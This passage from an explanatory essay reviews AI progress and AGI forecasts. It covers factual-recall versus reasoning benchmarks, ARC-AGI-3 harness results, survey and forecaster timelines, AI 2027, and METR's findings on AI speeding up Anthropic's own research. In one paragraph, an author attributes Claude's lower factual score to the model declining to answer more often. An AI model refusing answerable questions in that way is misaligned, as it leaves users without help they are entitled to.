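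| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with more reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (the hardest science questions) | 30 | 1.99 points |

At this rate, models of a given size gained about 24 points a year on difficult science questions and almost nothing on obscure facts. The 0.13 in the first row is too small to distinguish from no change. Developers had found ways to get much more reasoning out of the same number of parameters, but no way to fit in more facts. This would be expected if storing a fact, such as the year a museum opened, takes the same number of bits however well the model reasons.

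The SimpleQA row is based on only ten models, which is very few. Developers also had a strong incentive to train for well-known tests such as GPQA, so some of the gain may come from training for the test. But only a great deal of such training could explain the whole difference between a gain of two points a month and almost none.

Thinking helped much less with Li's questions than in the Google study. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, the average gain was 2.3 points. The gain was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure. This fits Calderon and colleagues' explanation, because thinking can help a model find a fact it has stored but cannot supply one it never learned.

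Newer releases of the leading commercial models do not always score higher on factual questions. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 77.2 per cent on Li's questions, while the later GPT-5.4 scored 72.3 per cent. Claude Opus fell from 73.5 per cent in version 4.6 to 61.9 per cent in version 4.8. Li attributes most of Claude's fall to later versions declining to answer more often, since a refusal scored the same as a mistake. Whatever the reason, these companies were not improving their models mainly by adding facts.

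### Skill and how fast a system acquires it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. He described skill as "merely the output of the process of intelligence" and argued that performance on familiar tasks is the wrong thing to measure. A measure of intelligence must account for what the system started with, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old.

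Suppose two programs each win 80 per cent of their games at a new board game, one after ten million practice games and the other after only 20. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent. With unlimited practice, or unlimited help from its designers, a program can become skilled at any number of tasks without being able to learn the next one.

Chollet's definition does not fit well with the claim that adding facts is sufficient. Adding assertions to Cyc gave it skill through more preparation, and such skill counts for little under his measure. Nobody has to accept the definition, though. A hospital looking for study patients cares whether the program finds them, however many person-years of preparation it took.

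Chollet also designed a test, ARC, in which a person or program sees a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another and has to work out the rule. People find most of the puzzles easy, and each has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little. By 2026 language models could solve nearly all the puzzles in the first version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on it, at 52 cents a puzzle.

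The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small interactive environments without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The revised edition of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the best score at launch as 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent.

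In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each used a different harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game, manages its notes and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The Standard score is the fair one to compare with other models' scores.

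Stored facts about the world do not explain a rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in half a year, because the environments are new to the player. The gap between Astra's two scores is even harder to explain this way, because both runs used the same model, with the same facts in its parameters. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had bet that AI would not need any undiscovered control structure. A harness that manages what a model remembers and considers next is at least a modest control structure, and it made a large difference on this test. A supporter could answer that the harness contained no scientific discovery, or that OpenAI had fitted it to this kind of task. Results for the same harness on very different work would help decide between these replies.

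A high score also doesn't show intelligence as Chollet defined it, because it measures how well a model plays but not how much training it needed beforehand, and a developer can generate any number of similar practice games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

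### Was the breadth necessary?

Lenat can still claim to have been partly right. His breadth hypothesis held that a program in an unfamiliar situation falls back on general knowledge, and all the strong reasoning models described here, including o3-mini, learned from an enormous range of text before they were trained to reason. o3-mini's score of 15 per cent on SimpleQA shows that it lacked little-known facts, but does not show that it lacked common knowledge, such as that people stay dead or that a box won't fit inside a fountain pen.

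The broad common sense that Lenat wanted may not take much memory to store. In Li's test, a model with half a billion parameters could answer the easiest questions, and one with 7.6 billion could answer the next level. Larger models mainly added obscure facts. The questions were about places and institutions rather than common sense, but everyday facts also appear often in text, directly or by implication, and models learn what appears often. If common sense takes little memory, a small model can have it, and a huge model can use most of its memory for obscure facts. That would explain how o3-mini could know so little trivia and still reason well.

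OpenAI drew a similar conclusion when it announced GPT-4.5. It described learning from text and learning to reason as complementary approaches, and expected more knowledgeable models to be a stronger foundation for reasoning. The jump in mathematics from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 supports this, though OpenAI was also promoting its largest model.

The gains in reasoning from 2024 to 2026 came mostly from training methods, computation and better software, none of which required people to supply more facts about the world.

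It is harder to show that broad knowledge was necessary than that it wasn't enough. The models in Li's comparison differ in the obscure facts they know, but they all know the common ones. None of these studies removed a model's everyday knowledge while leaving its reasoning methods intact, which would be very difficult because both depend on the same weights. The evidence for necessity is therefore good but only circumstantial, since it rests on the fact that all strong general reasoners were trained on a wide range of text.

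If methods count as knowledge, Lenat was right almost by definition, because reasoning training adds knowledge too. A model that has practised ten thousand proofs has presumably acquired many methods. But no person could have written those methods down as assertions, and the developers didn't try. The models learned them by trial and error, which Lenat's plan had left until after hand entry and reading.

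## 2016 to 2026: how the forecasts have fared and what is forecast now

By December 2026, several well-known forecasts from the previous forty years had passed or nearly reached their target dates. The forecasters, most of whom reasoned from the steady growth of computing power, did not share Lenat's view that someone had to type in what a machine needed to know.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030, and he thought robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. But Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, and by 2009 a desktop computer with two good graphics cards could roughly match it. Neither had anything like human intelligence, so either Moravec's estimate for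 the brain was too low or speed was not the main thing missing.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, forecast in 1993 that intelligence greater than human would appear within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His definition also covered people who became superhumanly intelligent through a close link with a computer or through biology.

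The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a machine to match human intelligence by 2029, and he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that one would pass a Turing test by then. Their rules give each judge two hours with each candidate, so the five-minute tests that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 don't settle the bet. Kurzweil also predicted that the "singularity", after which people could no longer foresee what would happen, would come in 2045. *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia article, summarises his reasoning that the power of all computers would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades, and that superhuman AI would appear at around the same time.

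In a blog post from the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he worked out his beliefs more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the average was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He was 90 per cent sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The median of a lopsided distribution like this usually lies between the most likely year and the average, here at about 2027, so Legg was giving slightly less than even odds of AGI by the end of 2026.

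A reader, Carl Shulman, objected that anyone so sure of an eighteen-year window should explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both AI and neuroscience gave similar dates, but admitted that they might not be representative.

| Forecaster | Made | Expected | Due | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level robots common | 2038 | Open |
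| Vinge | 1993 | Greater than human intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the latest | First date missed, second open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level machine | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025, range 2018–2036 | Year missed, range open |
| Legg | 2011 | "Proto-AGI" with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language | End of 2019 | Missed |

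Legg seems to agree that 2025 was too early. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also be capable of achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Both dates fall inside the range he gave in 2009.

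### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts and its collaborators have repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, using nearly the same questions each time. The questions are about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is strict, since a machine that matched people at a higher price would not meet it.

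*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted (21 per cent) replied. The latest round took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which they analysed 1,580.

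| Round | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Years ahead | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives 2060 instead of 2059 for the second round, but the pattern is the same. The date barely moved in six years, then moved twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023 and another five by the end of 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the second and third rounds, which probably explains much of the drop. The organisers also widened the survey from two conferences and journals to six, so the two groups of respondents are not quite comparable.

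Researchers' horizon shrank from 45 years to 18 in about eight years, so these answers don't fit the joke that AGI is always twenty years away. If the horizon had stayed at 45 years, researchers would have named 2069 in 2024. The new horizon does, however, fall within the familiar range of ten to twenty years.

The single date for each round is the result of a good deal of processing. Each respondent gives only three points, such as the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. For example, suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 95, 40 and 30 per cent. The mean is 55 per cent and the median is 40, so the group reaches an even chance by 2045 if the analysts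 use the mean, but only later if they use the median.

The wording of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance reaches a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. The second group's answers tended to imply later dates.

The latest sample's organisers also think it includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. Those researchers have seen more of the newest systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans, so it isn't obvious which way including more of them would move the forecast date.

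### Every task or every occupation

The largest difference in the table is between the two dates for the same round. In December 2024, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, 56 years later.

For both questions, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them. It defined an occupation as fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

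Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The forecast date for all jobs should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the groups were similar and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The organisers say the reason isn't clear.

People may read "every task" and think of a typical task. If a nurse's job has twenty tasks, and a machine has an independent 95 per cent chance of being able to do each one, the chance that it can do all twenty is only 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to estimate dates for several particular jobs and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a difficult job, they were likely to give a later date for all occupations.

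An earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines would be able to do. The median answers gave an even chance of 90 per cent of tasks in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50. On these forecasts, two people who agree about how machines will progress would still expect AGI 25 years apart, in 2043 or 2068, if one defines it as 90 per cent of tasks and the other as 99 per cent.

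### Too slow, and then too fast

Many forecasts of how AI would score on tests a few years ahead were too low. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for experienced forecasters to predict the best score AI would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13 per cent, but the best model scored 50 per cent.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. That gives the experts a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, where lower is better and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.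 This is only one question, but the institute wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

AI researchers made similar errors. In 2016 they expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so in 2022. In the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they expected theorems fit for top journals to take 22 years and the solution of a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to take 27. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of these, the Riemann Hypothesis. A computer can check the 76,000-line proof. If the report is right, the result came 24 years early, although a person shared the work and the survey was about what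 AI could do.

The best-known forecast that looked too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly produce successors far more intelligent than people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, but the team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year. Legg had drawn the same distinction between the median and the most likely year.

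The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median as 2028 in April 2025 and the end of 2029 by August. His median later moved to about 2030. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that the forecast had never had a sound basis. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that by January 2026 the team expected AI that could program on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

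The authors also graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on their measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, something they had expected two years after publication would take about three. Results varied widely between measures. The AI companies' revenue had reached 80 per cent of the forecast and later passed it, but AI's speed-up of AI research, on which the whole scenario depends, was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted.

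The evidence on that point changed on 5 November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published findings from an eleven-week examination of internal data at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores on an index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about twice the old pace, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration.

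Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes some of what METR could publish, including scores for three internal models that are better than any publicly released model.

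The AI Futures Project calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario that had looked too fast in January. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4 per cent chance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies the automation of AI work, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. People who follow these measurements professionally had therefore changed their minds in both directions within about a year.

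### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The present forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they refer to different machines.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Year | Years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI that outdoes human AI researchers | 2027 | 1 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 2028 | 2 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 | 2 |
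| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI | 2032 | 6 |
| Karpathy | AI that can do any economically valuable task | Mid-2030s | About 10 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 16 |
| Superforecasters, June 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | 21 |
| Expert panel, June 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |

On Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, a system counts as "weakly general" if it can pass a Turing test, answer 90 per cent of a set of Winograd-style questions, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game in under 100 hours of play. The harder definition adds a two-hour Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car from its instructions. Both definitions list specific tasks, and a machine could do all of them and still be poor at most jobs.

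The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and 2050 as the median year if that happened. These answers imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, half of the 80 per cent. Without assuming that the panel would agree before 2100, the date for an even chance would be later than 2050.

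Definitions don't account for all the disagreement. The AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That capability is close to the institute's definition, but the date is more than twenty years before its experts' median. Many of the experts answered before METR's report, but a few months can hardly explain the difference. The two groups disagree about whether AI will continue to speed up its own development. Even Mowshowitz, who takes the possibility seriously, thought some people were overreacting to one report, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

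Others doubt both the dates and the method. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has said that AGI is about a decade away. In September 2026, Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. A generally intelligent language model would prove him wrong, but his objection includes no date that can be checked.

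Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. About 22 per cent said AGI already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. Yet 52 per cent said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that some researchers expect a breakthrough soon. Such a forecast is hard to justify given Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between known work and new insight.

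Only the AI Impacts date now falls clearly between ten and twenty years ahead. Karpathy's is about ten years away, and the superforecasters' is just over twenty. The familiar forecast of ten to twenty years has become less common, mostly because forecasters now give shorter ones.

### From counting facts to timing tasks

Minsky and Lenat based their estimates on how many facts a machine would need, while Moravec and Kurzweil based theirs on calculations per second. Both are measures of what goes into a machine. Cyc passed the sizes Lenat had named, and computers passed the speed Moravec had named, but general intelligence did not arrive at either point. In 2009, Legg wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms.

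METR instead measures what comes out. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this was useful. Models soon learn to ace any single test, and scores on the next one aren't comparable, so nobody could draw a long trend. METR timed human experts on tasks lasting from a second to many hours and used those times as a common scale. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

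chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that *h* was 4 hours 49 minutes for the model, released in November 2025, but that it succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of only 27 minutes. These two figures give a *k* of about 0.58 in the formula, so the model would succeed at a 20-hour task about 30 per cent of the time.

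From 2019 to 2025, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The next table extends these trends from Opus 4.5 to tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours), assuming the 80 per cent horizon grows at the same rate as the 50 per cent horizon.

| Success rate required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
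|---|---|---|
| 50% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 80% | September 2028 | November 2030 |

All four dates start from the same model, yet they differ by more than three years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which months-long AI research projects are automated by mid-2028, well within this range. None of these dates is a forecast for AGI. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have results that a computer can check, unlike much of a manager's or a teacher's work.

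Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes the trend badly misleading. Using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, he finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real work than the trend implies. At OpenAI, the length of tasks completed with 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. He had no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Both findings could be right if AI is improving quickly at tasks that are easy to check and slowly at the rest.

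A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how much progress remains as well as how fast it is made. If AGI requires another ten years of progress at the pace of 2024, it would take nearly eight years at METR's lower figure of 1.3 times that pace, and a little over three at the upper figure of three times. If it requires forty years of such progress, the same figures give 31 and 13 years. METR can narrow the range of speeds by collecting more data, but nobody has a way to measure how much progress remains. Lenat had the same problem, since he could count the assertions his staff entered each year but could not determine how many would be enough.

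Speed and distance also interact. If AI does more of the research, each improvement brings the next one sooner, so a small error in estimating this effect today becomes a large error in the date. The AI Futures Project's forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the group published it partly to argue for one. If companies and governments do slow down, AGI may well not arrive in 2027, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or people acted on it.
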